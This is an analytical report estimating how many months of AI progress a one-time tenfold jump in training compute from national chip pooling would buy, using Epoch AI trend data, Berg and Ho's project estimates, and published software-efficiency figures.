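# How many years of AI progress a one-time tenfold jump in training compute buys

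## What the question asks and where the tenfold figure comes from

Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of additions and multiplications on specialised chips. The total number of these operations is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP, or floating point operations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Some writers on AI policy have asked what would happen if a government combined the chips of rival companies in one project. The project could then train a model with more compute than any single company could manage, perhaps up to ten times more.

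A one-time tenfold jump in training compute equals about 18 months of ordinary compute growth, but fewer months of total AI progress if software stays fixed. In an ordinary 18 months, the leading companies would also find better algorithms and better data, which reduce the compute a given capability requires. A project that made the jump in December 2026 would have as much compute as expected in mid-2028 but would still be using 2026 methods.

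### Training runs and chips

A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its day. Researchers write FLOP counts in shorthand, where 5e26 means 5 followed by 26 zeros. The largest known run used roughly that many FLOP, and Epoch AI identifies it as Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). Companies seldom publish these figures, so larger runs may exist.

The compute in a training run depends on the number of chips, their rated speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves and how long the run lasts. Chips differ, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts chips by comparing their rated speeds, with the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, one H100 performs about 7e21 operations in 100 days, and a run the size of Grok 4's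 would need about 73,000 H100s over the same period (own arithmetic).

A company's fleet of chips is much larger than its biggest training run requires. Most of the chips answer customers' queries (inference) or run research experiments. Doubling the fleet doubles the compute used in the largest training run only if the company gives that run the same fraction of its chips for the same length of time.

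### The step, the baseline and the unit

Any estimate of the time gained depends on three choices that people often leave unstated, so two analysts who agree on every fact about chips can still give estimates a year apart.

The size of the step is the compute of the project's largest run divided by the compute of some other run. Ten is a convenient value because forecasters usually count compute in orders of magnitude, but that is not evidence that pooling would produce a tenfold jump.

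The baseline is the other run in that ratio. To measure time gained, it should be the run that the leading firm would have made at the same date without consolidation. Comparing the project with an existing model overstates the jump in compute, because the leading firm would have increased its training compute in the meantime.

Many people who favour consolidation instead use a foreign rival, usually China, as their baseline. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from late 2025, puts total American compute at ten times China's and equates this with a lead of one to two years. That tenfold figure is different from the one at issue here, though the two are easy to confuse. It compares the two countries' total stocks of chips, and it held while American chips were spread across many companies. Pooling those chips would not increase the American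 total, but it would let one training run use more of it.

The two baselines also give different results when the rival reacts. Suppose the United States pooled its chips and quadrupled its largest run, and China then did the same. The American project would reach a given capability sooner than any American firm would have, but the ratio between the two countries' largest runs would not change. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), treats this reaction as a main uncertainty. It adds that a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less, and that China might try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. It concludes that nobody can yet tell whether merging would lengthen the American lead. Of these factors, only bureaucracy and lost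 innovation would also reduce the gain measured against a domestic baseline.

The answer can also be given in different units. One is months of compute growth, the time the ordinary trend in training compute would take to deliver the same step. This unit is the easiest to calculate but also the easiest to misread, because a reader naturally takes "18 months ahead" to mean that the project has the model everyone else will have in 18 months. Another is months of total progress, the time the frontier would need to reach the same capability through compute and software together, which is what most people want to know. An estimate can also predict capability directly, as a test score or as the length of the tasks a model can complete. The Astral Codex Ten essay uses two of these units, since it also describes a tenfold advantage as half a model generation to a full one, where a generation is the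 distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

### Berg and Ho's two estimates

People were discussing a merged American project before anyone worked out how large it would be. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in part IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project," that the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily under US government leadership. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation.

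*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), published by Epoch AI, is the most direct attempt to quantify such a project. Berg and Ho assume that the US government starts the project with ample political support, consolidates private computing resources, and that spending on compute reaches the same fraction of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. They state that they neither predict nor recommend such a project. Their analysis contains two estimates that are easy to confuse.

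The smaller one covers pooling alone. If the project gave its largest run the same fraction of its chips as companies do now, consolidation would multiply the compute behind the largest project by four to five. Berg and Ho judge that this would bring scaling forward by about a year. The four-to-five figure appears in a footnote, without a breakdown by company.

The larger estimate, which is also the headline figure, is a run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years early. Berg and Ho reach it in two ways. The first starts from the Apollo program's peak share of US national income, 0.8 percent, which would be about $244 billion a year today. Three years of spending at that rate would pay for a 100-day run of 1.2e29 FLOP, assuming H100-class chip prices and allowing for yearly improvement. The second uses projected Nvidia sales to American buyers of 27 million H100-equivalents, enough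 for about 3e29 FLOP in the same 100 days. Electricity does not seem to be an obstacle. The chips would draw about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average, but utilities had already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027.

Berg and Ho describe the 2e29 FLOP run as about 500 times larger than the biggest model of mid-2025, Grok 3, at 4e26 FLOP. Ordinary growth would have produced much of that increase anyway. At fourfold growth a year, the trend they take from earlier Epoch AI work, the largest ordinary run would have reached about 1.3e28 FLOP by the end of 2027. The project's run is about 16 times larger than that, which equals two years of fourfold growth (own arithmetic). Their two estimates therefore correspond to jumps of four to five times and about 16 times, and a tenfold jump lies between them.

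Much of the difference between the two estimates seems to come from how the project uses its chips, since Berg and Ho point out that Apollo-scale funding is in line with what American companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia's chips. The pooling estimate gives the largest run its usual share of the fleet, whereas the 2e29 estimate gives a single run the whole pool for 100 days. Private spending has also grown since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that worldwide capital spending on AI was heading towards $1 trillion a year in 2026, about four times the Apollo-scale sum. A government would now have to spend well above that sum to add to the trend.

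Berg and Ho give several reasons why their figures may be too high. The event that prompts a national project might be a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of chips. Buying on this scale would push up prices. And a developer that raises training compute a thousandfold has to do smaller trial runs first, which take time.

### How far pooling alone could go

The pooling estimate can be checked against newer data from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), which estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The last column of the table divides the five developers' total, about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, by each developer's figure (own calculation).

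| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | All five pooled, as a multiple of this developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 3.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.9 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 5.1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0 |

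Pooling all five would have given a project about three and a half times OpenAI's compute, somewhat less than Berg and Ho's four to five. The table shows a tenfold step only for SpaceXAI, which is the smallest of the five and therefore the wrong baseline. The intervals are wide, but if Google DeepMind were at the top of its range, it would be the leader and the pool would be only 2.8 times its size. Whatever the estimates, five firms together can't have more than five times the compute of the largest among them. A tenfold step would take at least ten firms, even if all of them were as big as the leader.

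A government could also take chips from outside the five developers. Epoch AI estimated that the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s, depending on how long new chips wait for installation. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of this compute, and the five developers together probably had under half. The rest runs smaller developers' models, image generators, scientific software, and the systems that choose advertisements and videos. Taking every working AI chip in the world, including China's, would have given a project seven to nine times OpenAI's compute (own arithmetic). According to Epoch AI, the American cloud and internet companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute at that date. If the project requisitioned everything these American companies had, including the chips they rent to customers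 and those they use for their own products, it would have roughly five to six and a half times OpenAI's compute.

In practice, some of those chips would be out of reach. AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, has the US president merge the leading American labs in late 2027. This raises the leader's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent, a 2.5-fold increase. The United States has 70 percent in the scenario, but the remaining 20 percent of world compute is in small clusters, serves critical uses, or is too hard to secure. These figures are fictional assumptions, and the leader's starting share is higher than OpenAI's was at the end of 2025. But they show that a merger multiplies the leader's compute by much less when its share is already large.

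Assuming that pooling alone gives a tenfold jump is therefore generous. A merged project could get closer to tenfold by reallocating its chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, and that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the merged project stopped serving customers and moved those chips to research, the gain from pooling would rise from three and a half times to about seven, and cutting back experiments could make up the rest of the tenfold jump (own arithmetic, assuming that the other labs divide their compute as OpenAI does).

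But a single company could make the same shift. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, running for 100 days at 40 percent of its rated speed, could have performed about 1.2e28 operations, some 24 times the compute of Grok 4 (own arithmetic). OpenAI has customers to serve and research to carry on, so it did not do this. A government might accept giving up that work where a company could not, and to that extent the larger run is an effect of a national project. It does not come from combining fleets, and anyone who counts it in an estimate should state what the project gives up.

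The shares have moved since December 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 figure. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spends part of that on renting data centres from SpaceX, so it now uses some of the chips in SpaceXAI's row of the table. If Anthropic catches up with OpenAI while the others grow as fast as OpenAI, the pool grows relative to the leader and the multiple rises from 3.5 to about 3.8 (own arithmetic). If these two outgrow the rest, the multiple falls towards two.

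## Dividing the step by the yearly growth of training compute

To turn a step into time, an analyst compares it with the rate at which the largest training runs grow anyway. Suppose their compute multiplies by g every year. After two years it has multiplied by g × g, and after t years by g to the power t. The ordinary trend delivers a step of size S when g to the power t equals S. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the time this takes:

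years = log(size of step) / log(yearly growth factor)

The logarithms can have any base, as long as both use the same one. In base 10, the logarithm of 10 is 1 and the logarithm of 5 is 0.699, so at fivefold yearly growth a tenfold step equals 1 / 0.699 = 1.43 years, or 17 months. Two years of fivefold growth multiply compute by 25, so dividing ten by five to get two years gives too long a time.

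When training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold step equals 1.53 years of growth, hence the figure of about 18 months. The step equals 1.66 years at fourfold growth, 2.1 at threefold and 2.5 at 2.5-fold. The table gives the results in months and adds two smaller steps (own arithmetic).

| Size of step | 2.5x a year | 3x a year | 4x a year | 4.5x a year | 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
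| 3x | 14 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 5x | 21 | 18 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| 10x | 30 | 25 | 20 | 18 | 17 |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the step, each doubling of the step adds the same number of months: six at fourfold yearly growth and about five at fivefold. An analyst who assumes a tenfold step when the true figure is fivefold overstates the gain by only five or six months. Pooling the five leading developers' chips at the end of 2025 would have given a project 3.5 times OpenAI's compute, which is equal to nine months of growth at the fivefold rate and eleven at the fourfold rate (own arithmetic). Berg and Ho judge that a four- to fivefold step brings scaling forward by about a year, which is consistent with the 12 to 14 months the formula gives at the fourfold growth they assume.

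### How Epoch AI measured the trend

The growth rate is based on Epoch AI's database of machine learning models, which includes estimates of their training compute where Epoch AI can make them. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the database now covers more than 3,700 models, the oldest from 1950. Its main analysis of the trend uses models released between 2010 and May 2024.

That analysis covers notable models and frontier models. A model is notable if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, it has historical importance, or many people use a product built on it. A frontier model is one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. This definition depends on compute alone, though "frontier" elsewhere usually means the most capable models. The table shows the growth rates that Epoch AI found. The last column, calculated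 for this report, shows how long a tenfold rise would take at each rate.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Months for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x | 20 |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x | 17 |
| Frontier models, leaving out two AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x | 19 |
| Frontier models, including them | after 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8x–4.1x | 23 |
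| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x | 17 |

Epoch AI summarizes these results as four- to fivefold growth per year. It also found that training compute for the largest models grew about fivefold per year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and sevenfold at Meta, with wide intervals.

Some of the spread comes from choices about which models to count. The Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used most of their training compute to simulate games. Their training compute was so large for the time that including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. For language models, the starting date matters more. Counting every notable language model since 2017 gives growth of 9.5 times a year, but these models began small and caught up with the largest AI systems only around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. Using 9.5 would convert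 a tenfold step into about a year (own arithmetic), but it would treat a period of catching up as the normal pace.

The slowdown after 2018 is harder to explain. Epoch AI suggests that earlier experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could expand them quickly until they reached about 1e22 FLOP, after which they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and the estimated date of the slowdown depends on the method.

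As a check, Epoch AI projected growth forward from GPT-3, at 3e23 FLOP in May 2020. At fourfold yearly growth, the largest model would have used 1e25 FLOP when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and 4e25 when Google's Gemini Ultra came out that December. At fivefold growth, the figures are 3e25 and 8e25. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 2e25 and 5e25, lie between the two projections. A forecast made in 2020 would have been much less certain, because the data then supported growth rates from about threefold to sevenfold a year. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, at 5e26 FLOP in July 2025, growth averaged 4.3 times a year (own arithmetic).

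Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for language models grows fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. At the rates in that interval, a tenfold step equals 15 to 20 months of growth (own arithmetic).

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, running them for longer and buying faster ones. For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the number of chips accounts for about 40 percent of the growth in compute, run length for about a third and chip speed for the rest.

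The three factors multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.17-fold yearly growth Epoch AI measured directly for the same group. They differ because developers disclose different details about different models, so each factor comes from a different set of models. Among the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the direct measurement. Developers may also have got closer to their chips' rated speed, by about 10 percent a year, but only 22 models have the data needed to estimate this.

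Consolidation increases only the number of chips, but the tenfold step should be compared with the growth of total training compute, which also depends on run length and chip speed. At 1.69-fold a year, the number of chips alone would take 4.4 years to grow tenfold (own arithmetic). Using that figure would greatly overstate the gain, because the leading firm would also lengthen its runs and buy faster chips during those years.

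Run length is also the factor most likely to stop growing. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020 and attributes about a third of that growth to longer runs. It considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, growth would fall to about 2.8-fold a year and a tenfold step would equal 26 months (own arithmetic). Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or by spreading one run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

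### Whether the trend still holds in late 2026

The public record of training runs is too incomplete to settle this. Grok 4 is still the largest known run, but Epoch AI acknowledges that after early 2025 it has limited data on closed models, whose developers keep the details private. If the largest run had kept growing four- to fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached between 3.5e27 and 5e27 FLOP by December 2026 (own arithmetic), but no run of that size is publicly known.

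Companies have enough hardware for a training run as large as the trend implies. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40 percent of its rated 8-bit speed, this site alone could perform about 4.8e27 operations in 100 days (own arithmetic), which is enough for such a run. It is not known whether Anthropic has used the whole site for a single run for that long.

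Outside estimates of individual training runs are a weak substitute for published figures, because they can differ by a factor of ten, as much as the jump in compute itself. In 2025 some observers suggested that xAI had completed a run of 1e27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* called that claim dubious and noted that other estimates were closer to 1e26.

A company's newest model can also be smaller than its largest one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first model in the GPT series to use less compute than its immediate predecessor. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a very large collection, then improve it in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. For GPT-5, OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training, using a smaller model.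 A smaller model uses fewer operations for every word it reads or writes, so each round of post-training takes less compute.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there is no published compute figure to check the forecast against. GPT-5 shows that a firm's latest release can be a poor baseline for the conversion. A project's run would look like a bigger step compared with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's ability to make a large run had not shrunk between the two.

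### Spending, fleets and world capacity

Because so little is known about recent training runs, analysts use quantities that are easier to observe. Most of these are growing more slowly than training compute did, and none measures training runs.

OpenAI's fleet of chips is the closest substitute. The company's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so their power use roughly tripled each year. Computing power grew faster because newer chips did more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that it roughly quadrupled each year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Outside forecasts imply that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power will quadruple in 2026. The largest training run can grow at a different rate from the fleet. If OpenAI's fleet quadrupled and its runs became 50% longer each year, the compute in its largest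 run would grow sixfold a year (own arithmetic). That assumes the run kept the same share of the chips, and GPT-5 suggests that the share can fall.

Spending is an even less direct measure of training compute, because the amount of computing that money buys depends on prices. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute bill at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. AI chips have delivered 49 percent more performance per dollar each year since 2023, which helps explain how training compute could grow fivefold a year while the cost of training grew only 3.5-fold. In 2026, however, demand exceeded supply, and by May hourly chip rental prices had risen by about 30 percent.

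Anthropic's compute bill was $9.9 billion in its latest reported quarter, according to the stock market filing described in Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Of that, $5.0 billion went on short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable long-term contracts. The bill was about $5.6 billion the quarter before (own arithmetic from Dina's revenue figures), and some of the increase probably paid for higher prices rather than more computing power.

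The world's total AI computing capacity is growing more slowly than OpenAI's fleet. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chipmakers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went on sale in volume, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth of the total stock will eventually slow to 2.5-fold a year too. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

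Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures how much work the world's chips could do in running AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Ordinary computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same year. The newer 4.6-fold figure is easy to mistake for the training trend because the two are so close, but faster service for agents does not allow a developer to train a larger model.

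The table puts these series beside the training trend. Its third column shows how long each quantity would take to rise tenfold (own arithmetic).

| Quantity | Growth per year | Months for a tenfold rise | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language model runs, since 2020 | 5x | 17 | Training runs |
| OpenAI's fleet, 2023–2025 | about 4x | 20 | Chips for research, training and inference |
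| Anthropic's compute spending, since 2023 | 4x | 20 | Money |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3x | 25 | Money |
| Largest single data centre, since 2024 | 3.3x | 23 | Room for a run at one site |
| World stock of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3x | 23 | Chips for all uses |
| Chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 30 | Additions to the stock |

Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

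The step and the growth rate have to describe the same quantity. Dividing a tenfold step in the compute of the largest training run by the growth rate of chip sales gives 30 months, instead of the 17 months you get using the growth rate of training compute.

### Why slower growth makes the step worth more

The evidence for late 2026 supports growth of four to five times a year in the largest runs, though the true figure is more likely to be below that range than above it. The fleets of the two biggest buyers are still on course to quadruple, and money does not seem to be the immediate limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. Lenders accepted this largely because Google and Broadcom, which supply the chips,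 agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped.

OpenAI's plans suggest slower growth in 2027, by which time it expects a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power use would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, its computing power would grow about 3.3-fold a year (own arithmetic). The largest firms' computing power also cannot grow faster than the world's supply of chips indefinitely.

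A given step is worth more months when growth in training compute slows. If the leading firm's compute grew fivefold a year, the firm would take 17 months to reach the compute of a project with a tenfold step. At threefold growth, it would take 25 months. The project's model is the same in both cases, and the extra eight months come from the firm's slower progress. A forecaster who expects a slump in AI investment should therefore assign a larger time gain to consolidation, provided the project can still make the tenfold step.

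The relevant growth rate is the one after the step, because that is when the firm has to catch up. A rate measured from 2020 to 2025 is useful only as a forecast of that later rate, and growth may slow gradually. Suppose the firm's largest run grows fivefold in the first year after the step and 2.5-fold a year after that. At the end of the first year, the firm still needs to double its compute, which takes another nine months at the slower rate. The step is then worth 21 months of compute growth, compared with 17 if fivefold growth had continued and 30 if growth had slowed to 2.5-fold immediately (own arithmetic).

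## Allowing for progress in software

The 18-month figure leaves out progress in software, meaning the algorithms and data that developers use in training. If better software cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, a firm that waited 18 months would use its tenfold compute about 5.2 times as efficiently as a project that made the jump today (own arithmetic).

### Effective compute and the corrected formula

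Researchers measure both kinds of progress on one scale, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. Anson Ho of Epoch AI explains the idea in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) with a graph of capability against training compute. Better software shifts the line to the left, so a developer reaches each level of capability with less compute. If new software triples efficiency, a run of 1e26 FLOP reaches the capability that would have taken 3e26 FLOP with the old software, so its effective compute relative to the old software is 3e26 FLOP.

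If training compute multiplies by g every year and efficiency multiplies by s, effective compute multiplies by g × s. A tenfold step with unchanged software raises effective compute tenfold, and ordinary progress takes this long to do the same:

years = log(10) / (log(g) + log(s))

With g at 4.5 and s at 3, effective compute grows by the product of the two rates, 13.5-fold a year, and so rises tenfold in 10.6 months. Adding the rates would wrongly give 7.5-fold growth and 13.7 months. The table shows how many months of total progress a tenfold jump in training compute is equivalent to (own arithmetic).

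| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Compute grows 3x a year | Compute grows 4.5x a year | Compute grows 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 18.4 | 17.2 |
| 2x | 15.4 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| 3x | 12.6 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| 6x | 9.6 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| 10x | 8.1 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| 50x | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

A tenfold jump in compute is worth less time when software improves quickly, because the leading firm then gains more capability without the jump. The growth rate of compute also matters less. Slowing compute growth from 4.5-fold to threefold a year adds almost seven months to the value of the jump if software doesn't improve, but less than one month if software improves tenfold a year.

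The same answer comes from multiplying the 18.4 months by compute's share of total progress, measured as growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. When software improves threefold a year, that share is 58 percent, so the tenfold jump in compute is worth 10.6 months. When software improves tenfold a year, the share is 40 percent and the jump is worth 7.3 months.

### How fast software improves

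Researchers estimate software progress in two main ways. They can pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the training compute used to reach it fell over the years. Or they can fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and release date, and attribute to software whatever improvement compute does not explain.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the estimate that much later work starts from. It fits a formula for prediction error to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), amount of training text and year. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose nearly threefold a year. This estimate covers only pretraining and includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

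Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one capability score and found a gain of about sixfold a year. Ho lists this result with others from 2025, including one by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker and one by Aaron Scher, and gives a personal best guess of tenfold a year for all of training. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averages four estimates and gets a lower figure. Half the weight in that average goes to an estimate of the cost of running models, not training them. The last column of the table converts each central figure into months at 4.5-fold compute growth (own arithmetic).

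| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Months for a tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3x | 1.5x–64x | 10.6 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3x | 2x–40x | 10.6 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 6x | 2x–50x | 8.4 |
| Scher, overall guess | 20x | 2x–200x | 6.1 |
| Ho's own guess | 10x | 2x–50x | 7.3 |
| Tadepalli's average | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x | 11.4 |

The ranges are of different kinds. Ho's and Scher's, for example, are 80 percent intervals, while the range for Ho, Denain and colleagues spans several families of models. All of them are wide. In Ho's interval, a tenfold step is worth anywhere from 5 to 13 months, and Ho warns that the guess might change from one day to the next.

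Efficiency growth is hard to estimate partly because developers disclose so little about compute. An estimate based on a handful of models can easily include a misleading pair. GPT-5, for example, performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used about a fifth of the compute. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise about 240 million-fold in a year, which is implausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) still uses the older threefold figure in its calculations.

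Post-training is another gap, because developers now devote much of their effort to it but have published too little for anyone to measure a trend. Ho points to an earlier estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, brought about a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. That gain is one reason to expect a rate above three. But developers may also train models to do well on benchmarks in ways that do not carry over to real work, so measured progress may overstate real progress.

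The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year for software progress, with training compute growing about fivefold. At those rates, a tenfold jump in compute equals 8 to 12 months of progress (own arithmetic). Three- to tenfold a year seems a reasonable central estimate for software progress because it covers most of the figures in the table. With that estimate, the jump equals 7 to 11 months.

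### Whitfill's objection

The statistical estimates also have a problem that more data of the same kind would not fix. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues modeled software quality as depending only on the year, as if every developer in 2023 had equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some developers have better algorithms than others, and that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work.

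The resulting error can go either way. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the statistical model attributes all of their models' better performance to the data, and the estimate of software progress is too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data, because they can lead the market without it, the estimate is too high. Whitfill simulated both cases, using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study and a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The method gave 16.5 percent when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

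To judge the size of the error in practice, Whitfill compared two measurements of how strongly more data reduces a model's error. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in experiments that hold algorithms fixed, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues obtained about 0.04. They divide by this exponent to calculate the rate of software progress, so a value nine times too small would make the rate nine times too large. Applying this correction to the whole threefold figure would leave software progress of only 13 percent a year and make a tenfold step worth 17 months (own arithmetic).

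That correction is probably too strong. Whitfill calls it a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Ho accepts that the objection could be devastating for the 2024 estimate but still expects gains of several-fold a year, partly because individual comparisons suggest similar gains. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

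### Gains to leave out of the software rate

Some published rates of efficiency progress, such as the fall in the price of AI services, don't measure what the formula needs. According to Tadepalli, the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, but prices also reflect better chips and commercial decisions. After an adjustment for hardware, algorithms account for about a threefold fall a year, and this is still a fall in the cost of running a model rather than training one.

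Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a subtler error. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability and took 3 percent of the compute to train. Researchers usually count only the small model's training compute, so distillation looks like a huge efficiency gain. But it requires a stronger model to copy, so it does not help the leading firm reach a new level of capability. An estimate that includes many distilled models therefore makes frontier progress look faster than it is, and a tenfold jump in compute look worth fewer years than it is.

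Analysts can also count the same improvement twice. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives the example of a company that uses 60 percent of its chips' rated speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40 percent because a larger number of chips is harder to connect. If its engineers then get back to 60 percent, the company might call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But a count of the operations actually performed already includes the recovery, so the software rate should not include it again.

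Byrnes is sceptical of high rates in general and thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, add up to less than a tenfold gain. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 (2019) at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. He suggests this could come from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold better use of the hardware and 8-fold better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, and together they would give about 1.7-fold a year over seven years (own arithmetic). However, the split is a guess, and the comparison leaves out what newer methods add at much larger scales.

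### Algorithms that gain more from larger runs

The corrected formula assumes that better software reduces the compute needed for small and large training runs by the same percentage. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the best-known innovations, all the innovations together made training less than ten times more efficient.

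They then compared two designs at different scales. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common design for language models before 2017, reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer, which underlies almost all current language models, processes a whole passage in parallel. They trained both at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, on the same web text, and compared the compute each needed to reach each level of prediction error.

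The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. In the November 2025 version, it was 6.3-fold at 1e15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3e16 FLOP. The revised 2026 version gives 7.9-fold and 29-fold at two levels of error. The advantage grows because extra compute helps the Transformer more. According to the fitted curves in the revised version, ten times more compute cuts the reducible loss (the part of the error that more compute and data can remove) by 19 percent for a Transformer and 14 percent for an LSTM. To match the gain from a tenfold increase in Transformer compute, a developer using LSTMs would need to increase compute about 24-fold (this report's calculation from the fitted exponents).

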